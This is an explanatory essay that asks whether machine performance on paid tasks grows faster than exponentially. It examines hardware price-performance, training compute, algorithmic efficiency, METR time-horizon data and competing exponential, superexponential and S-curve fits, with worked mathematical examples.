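# Does machine performance improve faster than exponentially, and what would make it stop?

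## What is being claimed, and what would count as faster than exponential?

Computers have become cheaper and faster for more than half a century, and the methods for building artificial intelligence (AI) on them have also improved. Both kinds of progress have been roughly exponential, meaning that performance multiplies by about the same factor each year instead of growing by a fixed amount. Forecasters extend these trends to estimate when machines will do work that people are now paid to do, from writing software to handling insurance claims. Some expect the trends to continue at their recent pace, others expect them to flatten, and others make the bolder claim that the pace itself must keep rising.

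The bolder view, in its strongest form, is that performance on paid tasks rises faster than exponentially and will continue to do so unless it reaches a ceiling. The argument is that hardware improves exponentially, so the same money buys more computation every year. Algorithms, the methods by which a program learns and solves problems, also improve exponentially, so each unit of computation gets more done. Better chips speed up every algorithm, including the improved ones, so the two gains multiply.

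Some people in the industry make similar claims. *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (Suleyman, 2026) describes chips, memory, networks, software and investment as trends that "combine and reinforce each other". Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now works at Microsoft, calls the result exponential, which is a weaker claim than the one above. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a 2020 essay on the forum LessWrong, contains guesses that by 2030 algorithms would be 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than in 2020, budgets for the largest training runs 1,000 to 10,000 times bigger, and hardware 8 to 13 times better. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of 800,000 to 130 million times. (The writer later added a note of lower confidence about the algorithms.) Even those totals amount to steady growth of about 4 to 6.5 times a year over ten years, because multiplying steady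 exponentials gives a steeper exponential. Faster-than-exponential growth would need something more, such as progress in one trend that raises the growth rate of another.

### Exponential, superexponential, hyperbolic

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in each equal period. The factor can be 10 or 1.01, so exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday English the word means "very fast". On a logarithmic plot, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by ten, exponential growth is a straight line.

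Growth is superexponential, or faster than exponential, when the yearly growth factor keeps rising, which bends the line on the logarithmic plot upwards. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case, in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

| Year | Exponential (doubles every year) | Superexponential (factor of 2, then 3, then 4 ...) | Hyperbolic (6 divided by the years left until year 6) |
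|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 720 | 6 |
| 6 | 64 | 5,040 | infinite |
| On a logarithmic plot | straight line | bends upwards | bends upwards, vertical at year 6 |

The hyperbolic column grows the slowest until just before the end. At year 5 it has reached only 6, while plain doubling has reached 32. Speed is therefore poor evidence that growth is faster than exponential, and a trend that multiplies by ten every year is extremely fast but still only exponential. Doubling times are better evidence. Every doubling in the exponential column takes one year, but in the hyperbolic column the first takes three years, the second one and a half years, the third nine months, and all the rest happen before year 6.

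No real quantity reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic formula always fails eventually, though it can fit well for a long time before then. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two students fitted one to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the formula did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, but from about 1993 actual growth fell behind it as birth rates declined.

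The definition requires the growth factor to keep rising, so a single speed-up is not enough to establish superexponential growth. Suppose something doubles every year for six years and every six months after that. Its logarithmic plot is two straight lines that meet at a corner, but a person who looks only at the years around the corner will see a curve.

### Moore's law, training compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

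Moore's law, the best-known hardware trend, is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who noticed that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* describes it as a doubling, about every two years, of the number of transistors that fit on a chip for the same price. Other writers use the name for transistor density, or loosely for chip speed, and these measures can improve at different rates. Suleyman, for example, compares eight Nvidia chips that trained a language model called BERT in 167 minutes in 2020 with eight newer ones that did it in 5.5 minutes in 2023. He contrasts this thirtyfold gain with the threefold gain that Moore's law would predict for three years. By his own dates, though, the two chip designs came out about five years apart, for which Moore's law predicts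 a nearly sixfold gain, still far less than thirtyfold. For the claim about paid work, the most useful hardware measure is price-performance, the computation per second that a dollar buys.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications. Suleyman says it has grown a trillionfold since 2010, from 10¹⁴ FLOP for early deep-learning models to more than 10²⁶ for the largest models of 2025, an average of about sixfold a year. Better chips account for only part of that growth. Developers also increased their budgets, buying far more chips and running them for longer. The simple version of the claim, hardware times algorithms, leaves out money, which is the largest of the three multipliers in *The Colliding Exponentials of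 AI*.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The standard example is AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the boom in deep learning. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* recounts OpenAI's finding that seven years later, developers could match AlexNet's results with 44 times less compute. Fixing the level of performance makes progress measurable, but it also limits which improvements can be measured. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that better algorithms can also enable qualitatively new capabilities. If no older method could do a task with any amount of compute, there is no earlier figure to compare with.

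Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. If a model uses 100 times the training compute of its predecessor, and algorithms have become 10 times more efficient in between, its effective compute is 1,000 times greater, which means the old methods would have needed 1,000 times the old compute to do as well. Suleyman uses the phrase differently, to mean the arithmetic that chips actually perform after allowing for the time they spend waiting for data. His forecast of a thousandfold rise in "effective compute" by the end of 2028 is therefore hard to compare with other people's figures.

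### Performance has no natural unit

All of these are inputs, but the claim is about performance, which has no agreed measure. A child's growth curve has the same shape in metres or feet because a fixed factor converts one to the other. Machine performance can be measured as the percentage of correct answers, dollars per finished task, or the length of job a machine can manage. No fixed factor converts between these, so changing the measure can change the shape of the curve.

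The image-recognition programs that followed AlexNet show exponential progress on one measure and a plateau on another. They were tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which a program has to name the object. From 2012 to 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell along a clean exponential, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. But one reader commenting on *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* objected that ImageNet scores had flattened out at about human level or a little below. Another replied that the best models were by then more accurate than the human-made labels used to mark them, so some of the flattening came from the test. The first reader also objected to the compute measure, because a problem becomes much easier to solve with little compute once somebody has solved it at all. The criticisms of both measures seem fair.

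A score is the most awkward unit because it cannot pass 100%. In an invented example, five models, released one per year, are tested on single steps of office work. In this example, a longer job is a chain of such steps, one failed step ruins the job, and steps fail independently. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* has an even chance of finishing a job of *n* steps when *pⁿ* = 0.5, so *n* = log 0.5 / log *p*.

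| Year | Single steps done correctly | Steps in the longest job finished half the time | Growth in job length over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 60% | 1.4 | 1.36 times |
| 2 | 70% | 1.9 | 1.43 times |
| 3 | 80% | 3.1 | 1.60 times |
| 4 | 90% | 6.6 | 2.12 times |

The score gains ten points a year, which is slower than exponential growth, so its curve bends downwards on a logarithmic plot. Job length for the same models grows faster than exponentially, and would become infinite if the score reached 100% in year 5. If the failure rate had halved every year instead, job length would have roughly doubled every year, giving close to a straight line on that plot, while the score slowly approached 100%. These figures don't describe any actual product, because real models can notice and repair their mistakes, but they show that the choice of unit alone can determine whether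 growth is superexponential.

A similar change of unit has happened in practice. For years developers compared models by exam-style scores, which worked less well for agents, systems that carry out a task on their own over minutes or hours. METR, a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, switched to measuring task length. According to The Indian Express, METR paid expert programmers to do a set of software tasks, timed them, and then gave the tasks to AI agents. The resulting measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It doubled about every seven months at first and later every three to four months. This could be a single switch to a faster exponential, or growth could be faster than exponential, in which case the doubling time would keep shrinking.

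In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on it, that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence" is super-exponential. If resources grow exponentially, the first claim implies that intelligence grows linearly over time. The second describes an exponential fall in cost. Only the third describes growth faster than exponential, and Altman offers no measurement of value. If value were only exponential in intelligence, the exponential would undo the logarithm, and value would grow as some power of resources, which is still exponential growth over time.

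Anyone can make a rising line superexponential by relabelling the axis, so the unit has to mean something independently of the argument. For paid work, cost per task and task length seem the best candidates, since employers already think in dollars and hours and neither measure has a built-in maximum. But cost can keep falling on tasks that were easy to begin with, and METR's task lengths come from programming and AI research. Effective compute has no maximum either, but it measures what goes into a model, not how much useful work comes out. A claim of faster-than-exponential progress would be fairly convincing if the upward bend appeared in both dollars and hours, and much less so if it appeared only in a unit chosen after looking at the data.

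### What "silicon ceiling" means

A silicon ceiling here means a level at which machine performance on paid tasks stops rising for good. Forecasters have no settled definition of the phrase. Management consultants use it for an unrelated problem, the stalled adoption of AI by frontline employees. In BCG's 2025 *AI at Work* survey, 51% of these employees used AI regularly, and BCG (2026) declared that ceiling gone when the share reached 74%.

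The closest terms in forecasting concern hardware. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* examines, among other things, how much more computation engineers could get from a unit of energy. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, will stop improving because transistors can shrink no further. Hardware could reach either limit without a silicon ceiling if better algorithms or more chips kept performance rising. A silicon ceiling could also arrive while chips were still improving, for instance if funding ended permanently or the tasks left no room to do better. A perfect test score is not a silicon ceiling, because a machine that gets every answer right can still become cheaper or move on to longer tasks.

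In a slowdown, performance keeps rising, but by a smaller factor each year. In a pause, it stops rising and later resumes. Bengio and colleagues set out four scenarios for 2030, developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The slowing scenario is a slowdown as defined here. Its historical parallel is the discovery of antibiotics, which was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s and then tailed off as the easier finds ran out. The stalling scenario is harder to classify, because a plateau that lasts until 2030 could be a pause or a ceiling. Bengio and colleagues also describe a potential "ceiling" if disappointed investors cut spending and training compute grows more slowly. Under the definition used here, that would be a slowdown, because algorithms would still improve and investors can change their minds.

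They compare the stalling scenario to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Physics did not set that limit. Concorde carried passengers at more than twice that speed until 2003, and no airline replaced it with anything as fast. In 1965, nobody could have told from a chart of airliner speeds whether the next jump was five years away or would never come, and a few flat years of AI results would be just as ambiguous. Anyone arguing for a silicon ceiling therefore has to identify a cause and give some reason to think that more money, different chips or better algorithms could not remove it.

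## Do two exponentials multiplied together grow faster than an exponential?

Gains in hardware and gains in algorithms do multiply, but the product of two steady exponentials is only another exponential. Suppose one quantity grows as e^(at) and another as e^(bt), where t is time in years, e is about 2.718, and a and b are fixed growth rates. Then

e^(at) × e^(bt) = e^((a + b)t)

Multiplying two exponentials adds their growth rates. The product grows faster than either one, but its growth rate is still constant, so it appears on a logarithmic plot as a steeper straight line. Multiplying by more exponentials makes the line steeper but doesn't bend it.

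If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and doubles about every 3.1 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 15). On its own, compute would double every 5.2 months and efficiency every 7.6. The combined growth is faster but still exponential, because the doubling time stays at 3.1 months year after year. The table also shows the same two trends added together, which is a different case.

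| Year | Fivefold trend | Threefold trend | Multiplied | Growth over the year | Added | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 15 times | 8 | 4.00 times |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 225 | 15 times | 34 | 4.25 times |
| 3 | 125 | 27 | 3,375 | 15 times | 152 | 4.47 times |
| 4 | 625 | 81 | 50,625 | 15 times | 706 | 4.64 times |

These are round numbers, but forecasters use similar ones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) starts from compute growing by a factor of 2.6 a year and software efficiency by a factor of 5, for a combined factor of 13.

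The two trends may not be separate, since researchers with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, but that link isn't enough to make the product grow faster than an exponential. If efficiency rises as a fixed power k of compute, and compute grows as e^(at), the product grows as e^((1 + k)at), which is again a straight line on the logarithmic plot. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a richer model of this kind, in which spending on compute also improves algorithms. They conclude that growth in time horizons should be proportional to growth in compute, so horizons would grow more slowly if compute did.

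The multiplying argument in *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* does show that several moderate trends can together cross a threshold that none of them could cross alone, and sooner than a person following just one would expect. The essay cites a very rough guess by the writer Gwern that GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, would need about 2.2 million times more compute to predict text as well as a person. By the essay's estimates, hardware alone would fall far short of that by 2030, but hardware, algorithms and budgets together could reach it.

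The essay does not establish that progress accelerates, and its numbers are, if anything, evidence of a slowdown. Compute for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, mostly because budgets grew, and the essay calculates that the same trend would bring the cost of one training run to between $100 billion and $1 trillion by 2025. Its forecast therefore assumes that budgets grow only 2 to 2.5 times a year up to 2030. If budgets grow more slowly while the other factors keep growing at the same rate, the product of them all grows more slowly too.

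### Adding trends, and trends that speed up

Adding exponentials does produce acceleration for a while. The growth rate of a sum is the average of the separate growth rates, weighted by each part's share of the total. The faster part's share keeps growing, so the average keeps moving towards the faster rate. In the table, the yearly factor rises from 4 towards 5 and can never pass 5. If the two parts grow at rates a and b, and the faster part makes up a share p of the total, the overall growth rate rises by p(1 − p)(a − b)² per year. This increase is largest when the two parts are equal and approaches zero as the faster one takes over.

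Effective compute is a product, but many of the totals people plot are sums. A company's total machine output, for instance, might combine a mature service that doubles every year with a small new one that grows tenfold every year. On a log scale, the total would curve upwards for several years even though each service grew at a constant rate, and it would straighten once the new service made up most of the total.

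A product's growth rate can keep rising only if the growth rate of at least one of the factors being multiplied rises. If budgets doubled one year, tripled the next and quadrupled the year after, effective compute would grow faster than exponentially even if chips and algorithms improved at a constant rate. Spending can accelerate like this for a few years, until buyers run short of money.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a LessWrong essay, argues for longer-lasting faster-than-exponential growth in hardware. It extends a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which tracks the computation a dollar buys from 1900 onwards, and fits a curve with an exponent inside the exponent. The doubling time on such a curve keeps shrinking, though the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. By 2023 the doubling time was supposedly 0.93 years, while more cautious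 analyses put it at two to three years. The writer's explanation is that each computing technology follows its own S-curve (slow, then fast, then flat), so a study of one technology misses the acceleration that comes from switching to the next. The essay's curve implies roughly a thousandfold gain by 2030, whereas a steady exponential implies only about tenfold.

The writer fitted the curve by eye, however. In a simple check, a commenter who used to design chips found that a hundredfold gain in performance per dollar took about six years up to 2003, nine years up to 2012 and eleven years up to 2023. The doubling time therefore rose from roughly 11 months to 16 and then 20, whereas superexponential growth would have shortened it.

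### Progress that feeds back into itself

Feedback is the more interesting way to get acceleration, because a growth rate can then rise without any outside push. Let A be the level of AI performance and suppose that better AI makes further improvement faster:

dA/dt = cA^(1 + ε)

Here dA/dt is the speed of improvement, c is a constant, and ε (epsilon) measures the strength of the feedback. With ε = 0, a system twice as good improves twice as fast in absolute terms, which is the same percentage rate, so growth is exponential, as with compound interest. A feedback loop therefore produces superexponential growth only if the speed of improvement rises more than in proportion to the level already reached.

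When ε is greater than zero, the equation can be solved by moving every A to one side and integrating. Since A^(−1 − ε) dA = c dt, and A starts at A₀,

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − εgt)^(1/ε), where g = cA₀^ε is the growth rate at the start.

The denominator reaches zero, and A reaches infinity, at t = 1/(εg), which equals 1/(εcA₀^ε). Each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1. The next table assumes a starting growth rate that would double A in one year if it stayed constant.

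| ε | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Years until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 2.9 |
| 0.15 | 90% | 9.6 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 144 |
| 0 | 100% | never |
| −0.5 | 141% | never |

The hyperbolic example in the previous section, 6 divided by the years left, is the case ε = 1 with c = 1/6. The equation must stop being true by the date at which the formula diverges, and it could fail much earlier. Weak feedback is also hard to tell from none, since with ε = 0.01 growth could look almost perfectly exponential for a decade.

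In the last row, ε is negative because each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and this outweighs the extra help from better AI. Growth is then slower than exponential despite the feedback. In METR's simple model, for example, AI takes over more and more of AI research and software efficiency rises enormously, but subexponentially. The sign of ε for real AI research is an empirical question, which a later section discusses.

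### A measure that goes to infinity by itself

All of these mechanisms change how fast the technology improves. A line can also bend upwards because of how we measure performance, as job length did in the invented office-work example. Suppose skill rises by the same amount every year, and a system's time horizon, the longest job it can manage, is k/(S − s), where s is its skill, k is a constant and S is the skill at which no job is too long. The time horizon then becomes infinite on the day s reaches S, even though skill has risen at a constant rate throughout.

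The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has used superexponential time horizons partly because it expects some AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. An AI that could do this even on hundred-year projects and longer ones would have no finite time horizon, and exponential growth can't reach infinity in finite time. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore concludes that the trend "should eventually shoot to infinity".

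Second, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) suggest in *Timelines Forecast* that for people, moving from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. If the same is true of AI, systems that learn at a constant rate would double their horizon faster each time. They called this reasoning uncertain because AI systems have so far relied more on knowledge, and less on general reasoning, than people do. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%, and in the superexponential runs of their simulation each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

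The strength of these arguments depends partly on how time horizons are defined. METR scores an AI on whether it completes a task, not on whether it does better than a person would. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* points out that, under this definition, even a superintelligence might have a finite horizon, such as a million years. The essay also criticizes the argument from infinity as somewhat circular. If superintelligence requires a superexponential trend, that could be a reason to expect such a trend, or a reason to doubt that the present path leads to superintelligence.

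*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* raises another objection. A task may take people longer because it is harder or because it has more steps. If every step carries some chance of an unrecoverable mistake, however small, the horizon stays finite. As in the office-work example, the horizon roughly doubles each time that chance halves, so steady progress in reliability makes it grow exponentially, but no faster.

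That objection assumes that mistakes are "unrecoverable", but an AI that can run tests on its own work may notice and fix most of them. For this reason, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* judges that horizons on large software tasks with easily checked results are already "well into" superexponential growth. That seems plausible for such tasks, but plenty of paid work gives no clear signal when something has gone wrong.

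*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. It used the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and compared this with the time it took people. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. An AI therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An AI improving at a constant pace would appear to speed up between 2 and 30 minutes and then slow down again.

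This shows that the measure can make progress appear to accelerate, but not that it will do so permanently. The tasks run up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian note that the scale might be flat or steep beyond that. METR (2026) accepts that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but says there is little data on how superexponential it would be.

Forecasts depend heavily on this poorly measured number. According to METR, changing it alone can move the AI Futures Project's date for an AI that automates all of a company's coding from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, found that with his own settings, assuming a pure exponential delayed that date by five years, to 2034.

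### One jump or a rising rate?

The simplest test is to list the doubling times in order. In a hypothetical record, a constant growth rate might give doubling times of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 7 months, a single jump to a faster rate 7, 7, 4, 4 and 4, and a continually rising rate 7, 6, 5.1, 4.4 and 3.7. Comparing the first half of a record with the second can rule out a constant rate, but it cannot distinguish a jump from a steady rise, because both make the second half faster. Distinguishing them takes at least three periods, to see whether the doubling times keep shrinking or settle at a new length.

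According to *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, training compute for the largest systems doubled about every two years before 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, because budgets were nearly flat. Then budgets began to grow, and compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 until at least 2020. This change is better described as a single increase in the growth rate when budgets began to grow, although one smooth curve fitted to the whole period would show dramatic acceleration.

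Knowing the cause of a speed-up can help when the data are thin. In late 2025 Kokotajlo thought the recent speed-up in METR's horizons was probably not the start of a superexponential rise. Other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, including some for which nobody expects superexponential growth. There was also an obvious possible one-off cause. In 2024 companies had begun to spend far more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They couldn't keep expanding it at that pace once it made up most of their training compute. If this was the cause, growth should fall back towards its older rate when the expansion slows, whereas a true superexponential would keep accelerating.

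### Why a dozen points rarely settle it

Suppose a laboratory releases twelve models, two months apart, and their true time horizons follow Lifland and Jurkovic's superexponential rule. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, their central estimate for early 2025, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. An analyst who sees only the twelve models, the last released in month 22, fits the best straight line to their time horizons on a logarithmic plot.

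| Month | True horizon (hours) | Best exponential fit (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| 18 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| 22 (last model) | 82.7 | 64.6 |
| 30 | 1,380 | 320 |
| 36 | 39,700 | 1,040 |
| 45 | infinite | 6,200 |

The exponential and superexponential horizons never differ by more than 28% over the period with data, but fourteen months after the last model, the superexponential horizon is about twenty working years and the exponential one is about half a year.

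Real measurements are much noisier than 28%. *How to game the METR plot* cites METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even if the typical error in the example were only half a doubling (about 40% too high or 30% too low), a standard test for curvature would detect the acceleration only about one time in five. Measuring more models in the same 22 months would help somewhat, but waiting another year would help far more because the curves separate quickly.

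The real data behave similarly. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports a reanalysis in which four shapes, including an exponential, a superexponential and one that levels off, fitted equally well but gave different forecasts. The 95% range for when horizons reach 125 years was mid-2031 to late 2033 on the exponential and mid-2028 to early 2032 on the superexponential.

Hilton argues in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that it is unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to such data. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters replied that he mostly agreed about the data, which barely distinguish between the two hypotheses, and that his confidence came from the conceptual arguments. So they disagree mainly about how far to trust those arguments, and another careful fit to the same data would probably not change either's mind.

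### Early S-curves look exponential too

The same difficulty arises when growth is about to slow. A standard S-curve, the logistic, grows almost exponentially while it is far below its ceiling. It is about 1% below the matching exponential when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, about 10% below at 10% of the ceiling, and 50% below at half the ceiling. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and double yearly at first, one with a ceiling of a thousand and the other with a ceiling of a million. They reach 60 and 64 after six years, and about 506 and 1,023 after ten. Early data can therefore give a fairly good estimate of the growth rate but almost no information about the height of the ceiling.

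In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and found that its midpoint, where growth in hours stops speeding up, was in June 2025. Their curve fitted the measured horizons much better than METR's exponential did. But they minimised errors in hours, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. Measuring errors in hours also gives the last few models nearly all the influence on the fit, because an error on an early model with a horizon of a few seconds adds almost nothing to the total error.

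Their more elaborate version multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic abilities and one for reasoning, which means working through a problem step by step before answering. The basic-abilities curve reaches its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. Their product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, loses some of its growth rate as each curve passes its midpoint, and stops growing after the last. A run of separate breakthroughs can therefore look like one smooth exponential, but only while new breakthroughs keep arriving.

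They wisely offered this as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts that the next model released after their analysis didn't follow the curve. The essay compares this to the *World Energy Outlook*'s repeated, mistaken predictions that solar power would level off. Exponential growth has to slow at some point, but there is no particular reason to expect that to happen just when someone fits a curve to it.

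Nothing grows exponentially forever, but that principle doesn't tell us where growth will stop. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* starts from it and places the ceiling within about a factor of ten of human knowledge, arguing that data will run short and experiments take time. A commenter agreed that growth would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human level. Both views fit the same early data, so any argument for a nearby ceiling has to rest on what is expected to run out.

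## How fast does hardware improve, and is its growth speeding up?

When several trends multiply together, their combined growth speeds up only if at least one of them speeds up, and hardware has the longest record to check. The amount of computation a dollar buys has lately doubled about every two years. Its growth seems to have sped up over the twentieth century as a whole, but since about 2005 it has been steady at best.

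### Four trends that share a name

People use "Moore's law" for at least four trends, which have drifted a long way apart.

| Trend | Recent pace |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | doubling every 2 to 3 years |
| Cost per transistor | flat or rising on the newest processes |
| Price-performance | doubling every 1.7 to 2.5 years |
| Training compute of the largest models | doubling every 5.2 months |

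In 1965 Moore expected the number of transistors in a given area to double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years, according to *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011). So the first recorded change in the pace of Moore's law was a slowdown. By Nvidia's published counts, its P100 chip of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors and its B200 of 2024 has 208 billion, a doubling every 2.1 years. But the B200 is two pieces of silicon joined together, and counting only one of them gives a doubling time of 2.9 years.

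Cost per transistor has done worse. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, charges about $30,000 for a wafer (the disc from which chips are cut) on its newest process, according to press reports, against roughly $20,000 on the previous one. TSMC says the newer process increases density by about 15%. If these figures are right, each transistor costs some 30% more on the newer process.

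Price-performance can still improve, because designers keep finding ways to get more arithmetic out of each transistor. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years since the early 2010s. For 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and found that this ratio grew 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. That doubling time is quite uncertain, with a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Price-performance rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200.

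A chart of those three years bends sharply upwards because one product generation replaced another. The bend disappears over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, does about 37 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which is also an increase of 49% a year.

### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Chips that improve by a third or a half each year can't explain growth that fast. Epoch AI split the growth for leading models since 2018 into three parts.

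| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% |

The shares compare the factors' logarithms because the factors multiply. Their product is about 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 Epoch AI measured for total compute in the same data, because some models lack a figure for one of the three factors. The fivefold rate is higher still because it covers only language models and starts later.

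Doubling the number of chips doubles the cost, and so does running the same chips for twice as long. Higher spending therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the growth, even before allowing for the higher price of each faster chip. A second calculation gives a similar share. The cost of the largest training runs rises 3.5 times a year while their compute rises 5 times, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. On a log scale, spending accounts for 78% of the growth. If budgets had stayed flat since 2020, training compute would have grown by about 40% a year.

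Computing budgets have grown rapidly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers both training models and running them for customers.

One of the three sources of growth, longer training runs, should soon end. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish with a better model. On current trends, the largest runs will reach nine months around 2027. If nothing replaced longer runs, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, although developers could make up the difference by buying even more chips.

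Training compute isn't speeding up either. OpenAI estimated that it doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, compared with every 5.2 months since 2020. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth was easy while developers could use small clusters of chips, and became harder once the largest runs passed about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Growth in the supply of new hardware has also slowed. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release set off a rush to buy them, and Epoch AI finds that it has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

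### The case for a century of acceleration

Kurzweil used his chart of computation per dollar since 1900 to make the best-known argument that hardware itself improves faster than exponentially. By his account the doubling time was three years early in the twentieth century, two years in the middle, and one year by 2005. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he fitted this formula to calculations per second per $1,000:

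S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 |

Kurzweil also offered a mechanism. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that computing power is proportional to W. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, then dW/dt = kW, which gives an ordinary exponential. But people also devote increasing resources, N, to computing, so he wrote dW/dt = kNW. The growth rate of knowledge is then kN. If N grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and the result is his double exponential. The acceleration in this model comes entirely from the growth in resources, so if N were constant, computing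 power would grow only exponentially.

The economist William Nordhaus compiled a separate history of computing costs. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he writes that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. A fall that fast would multiply to a factor of about 10²³, far more than the 16 powers of ten on the chart beside that figure, so he probably means that the computation a dollar buys grew by 53% a year, doubling every 1.6 years. Growth before 1940 was much slower. Nagy and colleagues quote his 2007 paper, in which he found "a major break in the trend around World War II", when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones.

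The most careful statistical test is by Nagy and colleagues. They took six data series measuring how much an information technology device could store, transmit or calculate, and how much of each a dollar bought. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the points that set a new record, and fitted a curve that solves the feedback equation of the previous section, dA/dt = cA^(1 + ε), estimating from the data whether ε was positive, negative or zero. In all six series ε was positive by a statistically significant margin, so a single steady exponential does not describe the long-run record.

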